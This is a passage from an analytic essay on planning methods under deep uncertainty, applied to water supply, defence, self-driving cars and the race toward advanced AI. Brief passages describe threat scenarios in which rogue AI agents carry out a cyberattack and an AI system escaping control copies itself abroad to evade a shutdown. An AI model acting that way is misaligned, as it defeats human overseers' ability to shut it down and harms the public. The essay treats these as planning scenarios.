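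A fixed standard for success removes the need to compare plans within each future. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) prefer fixed standards for another reason: a plan's regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose the town choosing a sea wall accepts any regret up to 40. The high wall passes whether the sea rises a little or a lot, and the low wall passes only if it rises a little. Now add the option of building nothing, which costs 10 if the sea rises a little and 300 if it rises a lot. The high wall's regret after a small rise increases from 40 to 50, so each wall now passes in one future and the two tie, although neither wall has changed.

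If the town instead accepted any cost below 100, the extra option would make no difference. Mogensen and Thorstad think a fixed standard also suits catastrophic risks better. If every available plan led to the same catastrophe, each plan would have zero regret.

But planners still have to combine results from different futures. A robust plan has to do well across a wide range of futures, and Mogensen and Thorstad question how anyone can measure that range without giving the futures weights. Counting each future equally seems to treat them all as equally likely, which the developers wanted to avoid. If analysts count the same futures equally for every plan, they also in effect assume that a rival does not respond, because they treat the rival as just as likely to move fast under strict rules as under light ones.

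### A carbon study in which companies respond

RAND researchers built reactions into their models early on. Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for low-emission energy technology, and the two combined. Simulated companies chose among three kinds of technology based on the cost and performance they expected from each. They learned from companies that had already switched, and a technology could become cheaper as more companies used it. A subsidy that persuaded a few companies might therefore lead many others to switch.

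The model had more than 40 parameters, many of them highly uncertain. Robalino and Lempert used a computer search to find 1,611 combinations of values that fitted 1990s data on energy use and emissions and in which a new technology took at least 20 years to grow from 1 to 50 percent of the market. They then varied the five most important parameters and compared the policies by regret, measured in economic output up to 2045.

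The tax alone did best when companies were similar, learned little from one another and gained little from falling costs. When these effects were larger, the combination generally did better. The subsidy was never a good choice on its own. Policymakers who gave odds of about 1 to 2 that the wider benefits of early adoption were important would prefer the combination. Robalino and Lempert then searched roughly 5,000 more points for counterexamples and found that the tax also did best in a few other conditions, such as when companies did not learn from one another at all.

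The study could compare policies fairly even though the companies reacted to them, because each future specified the companies' preferences, caution and speed of learning, and these stayed the same under every policy. The model then calculated what the companies would do. In XLRM terms, the reactions belong under R, the relationships, and the uncertainty about their strength belongs under X, the outside factors. So the method as a whole does not assume a future that does not respond, though analyses that treat the reactions themselves as outside factors do.

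Robalino and Lempert admit that their model of learning is almost certainly a poor picture of how real companies share information. Their study is better evidence that RDM can include reactions than that any particular subsidy would work.

### Opponents who read the plan

The simulated companies chose only a technology and how much energy to use. They could not try to defeat the policy, as a real company might. In the study, the subsidy ended for good if low-emission technology had less than 20 percent of the market after 15 years. A coal producer that knew this could sell at a loss just before the deadline, then raise its prices once the subsidy was gone.

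Suppose three years of cheap coal before the deadline would end the subsidy, and an analyst gives each year an independent 20 percent chance of cheap coal. All three years are cheap in only 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, of her futures, so the danger looks negligible. But a coal producer who has read the plan can deliberately keep coal cheap for all three years.

Counting futures can therefore badly understate the danger from an opponent. If the model includes the price of coal, searching for counterexamples works better, because the analyst looks for damaging combinations however rare they are. The analyst would also have to search again whenever the government changed its deadline, because an opponent can switch tactics in response, while a company's caution probably stays much the same.

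Defence planners face this problem all the time. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied RDM to the mix of weapons that US aircraft should carry. This proof of concept suggested that the method could help planners prepare for a wider range of futures, but it did not show that the Air Force bought a better mix as a result. *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed possible planning methods for the Air Force and highlighted RDM. RAND produced both the review and RDM, so the review is not independent evidence.

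An enemy can respond to both the number and the type of weapons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a RAND analyst warned that an adversary could learn how many missiles the United States had and plan around the moment they ran out. The magazine's *Re-think the Weapons Mix* describes countermeasures, such as electronic warfare and decoys, that could reduce the share of precision weapons reaching their targets from nearly 100 percent to below 50 percent.

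A planner can stress-test a mix of weapons against a 50 percent arrival rate without knowing what causes that rate. But to choose between mixes, she has to know whether the enemy's defences depend on what she buys. Suppose weapon A reaches its target 90 percent of the time and weapon B 70 percent, and the enemy can halve the rate for one of them. If she treated these rates as exogenous, she would buy only A, but the enemy could then counter A and reduce its arrival rate to 45 percent. Buying only B would give 35 percent if the enemy countered B. An equal mix would give 57.5 percent even if the enemy made the better choice and countered A.

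### Self-driving cars and public trust

RAND has also applied its methods to an AI question that is older and narrower than the race between leading developers. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) documents a model of how policy affects road deaths over time. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* uses the model to compare allowing self-driving cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer.

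The analysts compared the policies in 500 futures. Waiting did not save more lives in the long run under any of the conditions they explored, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Early release also did better in the short run in nearly all conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* links the benefit to the cars improving faster once they are on the road. The cars' future safety therefore depends on the plan, as the spread of clean technology does in the carbon study.

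Early release could also turn people against the cars. According to the Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026), the self-driving car company Waymo reported that its cars had 91 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Yet in a recent survey only 13 percent of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving car, and 61 percent said they would be afraid to ride in one.

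A rough calculation shows how much the public's reaction could matter. If 35,000 people a year die on the roads, cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers and cover a fifth of all miles would save 700 lives a year. Cars that are 90 percent safer and cover half of all miles would save 15,750. If anger over an early crash delayed these better cars by one year, more lives would be lost than the early cars would save in 22 years. If early experience brought the better cars forward by a year, the gain would be just as large. The case for early release therefore depends on whether the experience it provides brings better cars forward by more than the opposition it provokes delays them.

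Regulators would also need a way to tell when a car is 10 percent safer. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) found no standard definition of safety for self-driving cars, and noted that a car may be safe only under certain conditions. For example, a car that passed a safety test on dry motorways might still be unsafe on icy city streets.

### Whether the methods improve decisions

Many water agencies use DMDU, but that does not show they get better results. Agencies may adopt a method because it is well known, because a consultant recommends it or because it helps them justify a plan. A Southern California agency added regular checks to its plan, and analysts used a model to estimate the gain. The result is useful because it shows that the revised plan did better under the analysts' assumptions, but it does not show that customers will have more reliable or cheaper water.

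Better evidence would be hard to collect. It takes decades to see whether a water plan works, and each region experiences only one sequence of wet and dry years. Agencies that adopt new methods may also have more money or better staff. Even if the method reduced failures from 60 to 15 percent, a study would need about 17 agencies that use it and 17 that don't to have a good chance of detecting the difference. For a reduction from 30 to 20 percent, it would need nearly 300 in each group.

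RDM's developers have called for more evaluation of its effects. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that DMDU can repair the "fractured conversations" among experts, decision-makers and the public. That claim would be easier to test than whether DMDU prevents water shortages decades from now. Researchers could compare similar groups with and without DMDU, and measure whether their members understood one another better or reached agreement more often.

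Much of the methods' record consists of adoption and simulated results, which weakens the premise that they succeeded on problems that do not respond to the plan. It also weakens the argument for using them on AI because they succeeded in water, since there is less evidence of that success than the number of applications suggests.

Mogensen and Thorstad argue that if RDM is a practical rule of thumb, it needs a track record, and that in 2020 it was too new to have a suitable one. Evidence that traditional forecasting fails under deep uncertainty is not enough, because it does not favour RDM over the other alternatives. They also cite research on heuristics, simple rules whose success depends on where people use them. Copying the majority, for instance, can work well in a stable environment and badly just after conditions change. So even good results in water planning would be a guide to AI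 only if the two fields were alike in whatever made the method work.

The case for RDM must then rest mostly on its reasoning. Mogensen and Thorstad find its central intuition appealing: the plan that is best on one's best guess may be disastrous under other estimates that the evidence also allows. They are less sure that planners should settle for plans that are good enough. They compare the futures, or the different probability estimates, to voters. If 60 percent of voters prefer some mix of tax and subsidy but split evenly between two versions, a tax-only plan can win with 40 percent. Letting voters approve every acceptable plan avoids this, which supports settling for "good enough". But other voting systems might do better without a cut-off for what is acceptable.

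Helgeson sees the value of DMDU methods in how they help people set up a decision. Standard decision theory starts from a finished table of options, possible states and outcomes. Under deep uncertainty, producing that table is much of the difficulty, and DMDU helps people discover new options and decide which uncertainties matter. This help does not depend on counting futures or calculating regret, so it should still be useful in problems where others respond to the plan.

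A poor framing can still mislead. Helgeson describes a study of four reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin, in which subtle changes to how analysts set up the problem produced significantly different sets of best plans. In the example of strict and light AI rules, the analyst's choice to list the rival's speed as a future or as a response likewise settled much of the answer.

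## Versions of the method that model opponents and reactions

Analysts who describe futures by response rules can compare plans fairly, but they still have to decide which rules to include.

### One decision analysed three ways

Suppose a government must choose between two plans for advanced AI. Under plan A, it builds as fast as it can. Under plan V, it offers its rival an agreement on limits that both sides can verify. The table gives invented payoffs to the government, where higher is better.

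| | Rival is fast | Rival is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 60 | 80 |
| Plan V | 40 | 90 |

One analyst treats the rival's speed as exogenous and compares the plans at each speed. Plan V has a regret of 20 if the rival is fast, and plan A has a regret of 10 if the rival is slow. A is therefore the minimax-regret choice.

A second analyst thinks the rival may react, so each of her futures is a rule for how the rival responds. The rival might always go fast, always go slow, or match the government by going fast after A and slow after V. Against a matching rival, the government gets 60 from A and 90 from V. The largest regret is now 30 for A and 20 for V, so she recommends V.

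A third analyst adds a rival to the analysis. This rival would exploit V by racing while the government held back, but A would deter it from racing. V's largest regret rises to 40, so the recommendation goes back to A.

| Response rule | Payoff from A | Payoff from V | Regret of A | Regret of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 60 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Always slow | 80 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Matches the government | 60 | 90 | 30 | 0 |
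| Deterred by A, exploits V | 80 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The three analysts disagree about which response rules are plausible. They agree on every payoff in the first table, and none has made an arithmetic mistake.

They can at least look for evidence of how rivals would respond. Mengesha and colleagues note that Anthropic's policy of February 2026 makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals, so at least one company says it would match them. A rival that exploits a slowdown is plausible only if it could race for some time without the government noticing, which depends on how good the verification is.

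Minimax regret ignores likelihood, so anyone who gets a far-fetched rule onto the list can change the result. It would be more informative to report that A is better against rivals who always race or who exploit restraint, and that V is better against the other two. Officials would then have to judge which kind of rival they face.

### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis puts probabilities on an opponent's responses. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) presents it as an answer to faults in game theory, which assumes that the players know too much about one another, and in conventional risk analysis, which leaves out the opponent's strategic thinking.

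*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) explains how an analyst advises one side. She first writes down the opponent's decision as he might see it, including his options, aims and beliefs. Because she is unsure of his aims and beliefs, she gives each a probability distribution. A computer then draws one set of aims and beliefs at random, works out how that opponent would respond to each of her side's plans, and repeats this thousands of times. If he goes slow after plan V in 700 of 1,000 draws, she puts the chance of that response at 70 percent. Finally, she picks the plan with the best expected result.

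In the AI example, she needs only two probabilities from all this: the chance *a* that the rival goes slow after A, and the chance *v* that it goes slow after V. Plan A is worth 60 + 20*a* and plan V is worth 40 + 50*v*, so V is better when

*v* > 0.4 + 0.4*a*

If the rival would never slow down after A, V is the better plan as long as the chance that the rival slows down after V is above 40 percent. If the rival would slow down after A half the time, that chance must be above 60 percent. An analyst who assumed that the choice of plan did not affect the rival's response would set *a* equal to *v*, and would choose V only if she thought the chance of the rival slowing down was above two in three.

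The analyst may also be unsure how the opponent makes decisions. The opponent might look for an equilibrium, follow a habit, or assume that the analyst follows one. Banks and colleagues let the analyst give each possibility a probability and combine the results. They also show that when the defender moves first and the attacker sees that move, their method gives the same answer as standard game theory with uncertain types of opponent. In such cases, the method is mainly useful as a procedure for finding the inputs.

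Those inputs can require guessing what an opponent guesses. In an example from Banks and colleagues, Daphne and Apollo make sealed bids for a rare book that is worth $175 to her. She assumes that Apollo expects her to bid some random fraction of her value, and from that she works out his best bid and then her own. Banks and colleagues conclude that he would bid 90 percent of what the book is worth to him and that she should bid $161.67. But their formula for the bids Apollo expects is wrong, because it gives almost no chance that Daphne will bid $200 or less, when she is certain to. With the same assumptions and a correct formula, Apollo bids roughly three-quarters of his value and Daphne should bid about $138. The error would be hard to spot from the answer, because $161.67 looks like a reasonable bid.

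People may also hold inconsistent views about an opponent. In April 2019, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024, *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*) asked 96 participants whether Theresa May would call an election in the next 30 days, whether the head of Coca-Cola would announce a cannabis drink, and whether Rafael Nadal would enter a hard-court tournament. After forecasting each action, participants estimated its chance of success and the lowest chance of success at which the person would attempt it.

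About 30 percent of the forecasts conflicted with the participant's own later estimates. For example, a participant might think May's chance of success was high enough for her to call an election, yet put the chance of an election below one half. Nearly 64 percent of participants contradicted themselves at least once, and most of the conflicts remained after they had a chance to revise. The conflicts don't show which estimate was wrong, but they suggest that an analyst should ask experts about a rival's aims as well as its likely actions, and find out why the answers differ.

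The method can recommend a plan merely because the analyst knows very little about the opponent. In the formula that Gomez and colleagues use, the calculated chance that the opponent acts moves towards 50 percent as the analyst becomes less certain about his aims. With a 50 percent chance of a slow response to either plan, A is worth 70 and V is worth 65, so she would advise the government to build fast.

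*Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) applied the method to choosing convoy routes through a city during an insurgency, and reports that the traveller who used it had an advantage. That is encouraging, but the researchers also chose what the insurgents were like, while real analysts would have to guess what kind of opponent they faced. The calculations can also be demanding, and *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) identified no general-purpose algorithm for the class of models it studied.

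Under deep uncertainty, experts will disagree about the rival's aims and therefore about *a* and *v*. The analyst can rerun the model with each expert's views and look for a plan that does acceptably under all of them, much as Brown and Cox advised for defence against terrorists. However, she then gives up the single best answer the method was meant to provide.

### Letting the plan change the range of outcomes

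Robust optimisation applies the worst-case rule to a range that the planner sets for each uncertain quantity. In the standard version, the ranges are the same for every plan. *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (Nohadani and Sharma, 2016) lets the ranges depend on the plan.

In one example, a traveller wants the shortest route between two towns. Delays can lengthen any road by up to half, but the total delay is limited, so if one road suffers the maximum delay, the others suffer none. The planner can also strengthen one road in advance, which cuts its maximum delay from 50 to 10 percent.

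| Choice | Length without delays | Length in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 95 | 127 |
| Best route in the worst case, with no road strengthened | 97.4 | 110.15 |
| Best route and road to strengthen | 95.3 | 108.1 |

When one road on the third route is strengthened, most of the disruption can fall on another part of the route, just as an attacker might move to a less protected port. The route would be only 101.7 long if the strengthened road were the only one with a delay. The model accounts for this shift, so the planner does not overestimate what strengthening one road will achieve.

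The same idea applies to the water utility whose customers use less when prices rise. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) describes an earlier pricing study whose researchers did not know how demand would respond to price, so they used past data to build a family of plausible demand curves and optimised over all of them. A utility could do this with its own billing records, but there are far fewer records of how a rival government responds to offers of verified limits on AI.

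The planner has to say how each plan changes the range of possible rival behavior. Suppose the rival will certainly be fast after plan A but could be either fast or slow after plan V. The worst case is 60 for A and 40 for V, so A is better. If strong verification rules out a fast rival after V, V's worst case becomes 90 and V is far better. The calculation is easy, but its result depends almost entirely on whether the verification would work.

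A separate range for each plan also leaves out information needed to calculate regret. A rival that could be fast or slow after either plan might be ignoring the government, matching it or exploiting it. The planner can find the worst case for each plan, but she can't calculate regret without knowing which response to A goes with which response to V.

Large problems are also hard to solve. Nohadani and Sharma prove that robust linear problems, which are normally easy to solve, become NP-complete when the range depends on the plan. No known method can solve every large NP-complete problem quickly. *A Computational Study for Solving Decision-Dependent Robust Problems as Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025) treats these as two-level problems, in which the planner moves first and an imaginary opponent then picks the worst outcome still available. The difficulty could matter for a government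 deciding which of several hundred power stations and data centres to protect, but not for one with two options.

A more serious limit for AI is that the planner in Nohadani and Sharma's model decides once and cannot adjust to what happens later, so the model does not cover adaptive plans.

### Several planners sharing one water supply

Water researchers have studied cases in which several organisations share a supply and each has its own standard for success. In 2014 Jonathan Herman and colleagues examined four utilities in the Research Triangle region of North Carolina, which together serve more than a million people and can transfer water to one another in a drought. The researchers searched for good combinations of transfers, restrictions and financial measures, then tested them in thousands of futures with different climates, economic conditions and growth rates. They calculated how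 robust each plan was for each utility.

Plans that looked best under expected conditions often did much worse after small changes, and a plan could protect one utility at another's expense. Demand growth mattered most. If the utilities slowed it from about 3 percent a year to 2.4 percent, they became substantially more robust and had less to argue about. They can influence demand together, though none of them controls the others' demand.

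Separate results for each member are important because a plan can be good for a region and bad for one of its members. Suppose a water-sharing agreement meets city X's needs in 85 of 100 futures and city Y's in 80. Without the agreement, X's needs would be met in 90 and Y's in only 50. The agreement is much better on average, but X has a reason to leave. An analyst who reported only the average would recommend a deal that might not last.

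Later work on the same four utilities, led by David Gold, looked for compromises that would still work if partners departed slightly from their agreement. Antonia Hadjimichael and colleagues tested how hundreds of water users on the upper Colorado River, in the state of Colorado, would fare under different futures. They found that the conditions that cause trouble differ between users, partly because some hold stronger rights and partly because users can define a shortage in different ways.

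Anyone proposing plan V could use the same approach to check how the limits would affect the rival as well as the government. If the rival did better by racing than by accepting the limits, it would have little reason to agree. But small departures from a plan are a mild form of reaction. Neighbouring utilities also have contracts, courts and a state government to hold them to an agreement, and the United States and China do not.

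### Crisis games

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises use people instead of equations. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour format in which 10 to 16 participants play senior US national security officials facing a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. RAND's researchers have run hundreds of these simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

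In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack of unknown origin has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second turn, set a week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading around the world. The players found that some of the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. They wanted to deter or pre-empt further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan, if China was responsible, but they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly if the culprit was a rogue AI.

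The players also found steps worth taking no matter who was responsible, such as hardening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These steps form a robust plan in the DMDU sense, although the players found them through discussion rather than by running a model.

A second scenario is close to the choice between A and V. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran it six times for a report also titled *Infinite Potential*. China begins a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and an American company then says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage over China in return for an understanding with it. The players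 therefore disagreed about the payoffs, which the three analysts in the invented example took for granted.

The games do not model the rival's reactions. All the players advise the same side, and the organisers write both turns in advance, so China's actions in the second turn do not depend on the players' recommendations in the first. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with the same limitation. Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France first dealt with criminals who were misusing an AI model that their own government had backed. In the second turn, an equally capable model appeared that anyone could download and that had few safeguards. By then, the government's influence over the first developer was of little use. A policy could realistically fail this way, but the second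 model appeared regardless of what the officials had done in the first turn.

A second team playing China or a competing company would fix part of this, but it would cost more, and a team of Americans might guess wrongly about what Chinese officials want. Organisers can repeat RAND's format cheaply with many groups. For instance, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran a scenario about an AI-designed virus ten times with 119 participants for another *Infinite Potential* report.

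The choice of players may also affect the results. Across the four runs of Robot Insurgency, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. Girven says the exercises aim at preparedness, not prediction. They seem better suited to finding gaps in a government's plans than to learning how a rival would respond to those plans.

Other researchers at RAND do model the rival's choice. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) describe two countries that each choose between a baseline strategy and a faster one that pays less attention to risk. If the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risks of going faster, both are likely to accelerate. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. In the basic version, neither country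 sees the other's choice in time to match it, but in a version with repeated choices, it can.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a single round in which the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. In this model, repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes make the rivalry worse, while shared dangers, such as AI that escapes control, can make cooperation possible. Organisers of crisis games could use such models to script a rival's response to each choice the players might make.

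### Planning for capabilities instead of events

Capability-based planning tries to avoid depending on anyone's reactions. Planners list crises that might occur and ask what a government would need to be able to do in each one. They don't have to know which crisis will come, or why a rival or a developer would cause it.

The 2026 pilot by Mengesha and colleagues covered four threats: loss of control over AI, a small group seizing power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. For each threat, they chose three features with two possible values each, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They wanted to avoid a list that reflected whatever planners currently feared, like the 15 scenarios the US government used for national planning in the 2000s, 12 of which were about terrorism.

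The researchers then assessed one capability at a time, such as cutting off AI systems that are already in use. They judged whether it would help in each scenario, whether a government could use it without preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rated how effective it would be and how much harm it would do to others. A government might use the same ratings to choose capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing severe harm, or only those that would change the course of a crisis.

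Under most standards, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top. Mengesha and colleagues therefore suggest that a government could start on these before settling its strategy. But under the standard that counted only decisive capabilities, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while cutting off AI systems in use qualified in 32 percent. The researchers treat this ranking as tentative because the pilot was so small.

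They acknowledge that giving every scenario equal weight is a choice, because the result then depends on the mix of scenarios listed. Their method also does not specify when to invest in a capability, so planners would still need signposts.

They do not discuss the problem that people may respond to the capability itself. Suppose a government prepares to shut down dangerous AI systems by cutting power to data centres. Companies that object might move their computers abroad, and an AI system trying to escape control might copy itself to several countries beforehand. Raters who assumed neither would happen would overestimate how well a shutdown would work. Raters could allow for this by rating the capability twice, once as if nobody had prepared for it and once as if its targets had known about it for a year.

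The pilot also found little that would help with the race itself. In a scenario called "Winning the AGI Race", none of the 13 capabilities that Mengesha and colleagues rated was indispensable or decisive. They say this suggests either a gap in the list or a problem that is not about crisis response. The second explanation seems more likely, because the choice between A and V comes long before any emergency and its result depends on what the rival does next.

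### A registry of planned responses

Analysts usually have to guess other actors' response rules, but Mengesha proposes asking the actors for them. Under his Scenario Response Registry, a public authority would publish a set of AI crisis scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of power and water systems, and government agencies would each tell the authority what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts in these plans. For example, a developer might plan to move a dangerous model to a cloud company's servers during an attack, while the cloud company planned to shut those servers down. With the registry, they could find out before the emergency.

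The registry would therefore give planners some information about how others would react, at least organisations on the same side in a crisis. It would be much less useful against an adversary, who would have no reason to file an honest plan but would want to read other people's. Mengesha would let the authority publish the scenarios but restrict access to the responses. He says rivalry between countries makes a worldwide registry unrealistic, so he would begin within one country or between allies.

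Even friendly organisations might file plans they could not or would not carry out, or keep their plans vague to stay free to bargain. Mengesha identifies both dangers, along with the risk that companies or agencies gain control over which scenarios are included. He suggests rewards for good plans, such as access to public computing power, and bonds that a company would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger went off.

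The bonds might have to be very large. Suppose a pause would cost a company $500 million, and the authority has an even chance of proving that the company ignored its trigger. The company gains by ignoring the trigger unless the bond is more than $1 billion. A modest bond might be enough for smaller steps, such as sharing information about an attack within an hour. A company would be reluctant to file a strict trigger if its competitors could file loose ones, so the authority would probably need to set a minimum standard for triggers.

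### Riding out the race

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make itself less vulnerable to whatever happens on the way to AGI. It would do this by making the AI industry and its supporting systems more resilient and by developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities. They do not present the strategy as a way to win the race to AGI or to slow it down. The strategy draws on developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

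To see the attraction, suppose the government in the first example has a third option, plan R (for resilience), which pays 65 if the rival is fast and 70 if it is slow. R is the best plan only if the rival is always fast, but its payoff hardly depends on what the rival does. Its largest regret across all four response rules is therefore at most 25, however the two reactive rivals respond to R, compared with 30 for A and 40 for V. The three analysts could all accept R without settling their argument.

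This works only if resilience is nearly as good as the alternatives. If R's payoffs were 50 and 55 instead, its largest regret would be at least 35 and A would win again. The actual payoff from resilience depends on the danger. Backup systems might limit the damage from a cyberattack, but they would be little help if an AI system more capable than its developers escaped their control.

The strategy also depends more on rivals' reactions than plan R does, because Frelinger and Mueller want it to deter conflict. Abraham and colleagues describe how countries that try to protect themselves can unintentionally threaten others, especially when defensive weapons are hard to tell from offensive ones. China, for example, might see an American programme to disable its military AI as preparation for an attack, and speed up its own AI work in response. It would have much less reason to fear spare transformers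 for the American power grid. Players in Robot Insurgency asked for protective measures like these spares, including secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure.
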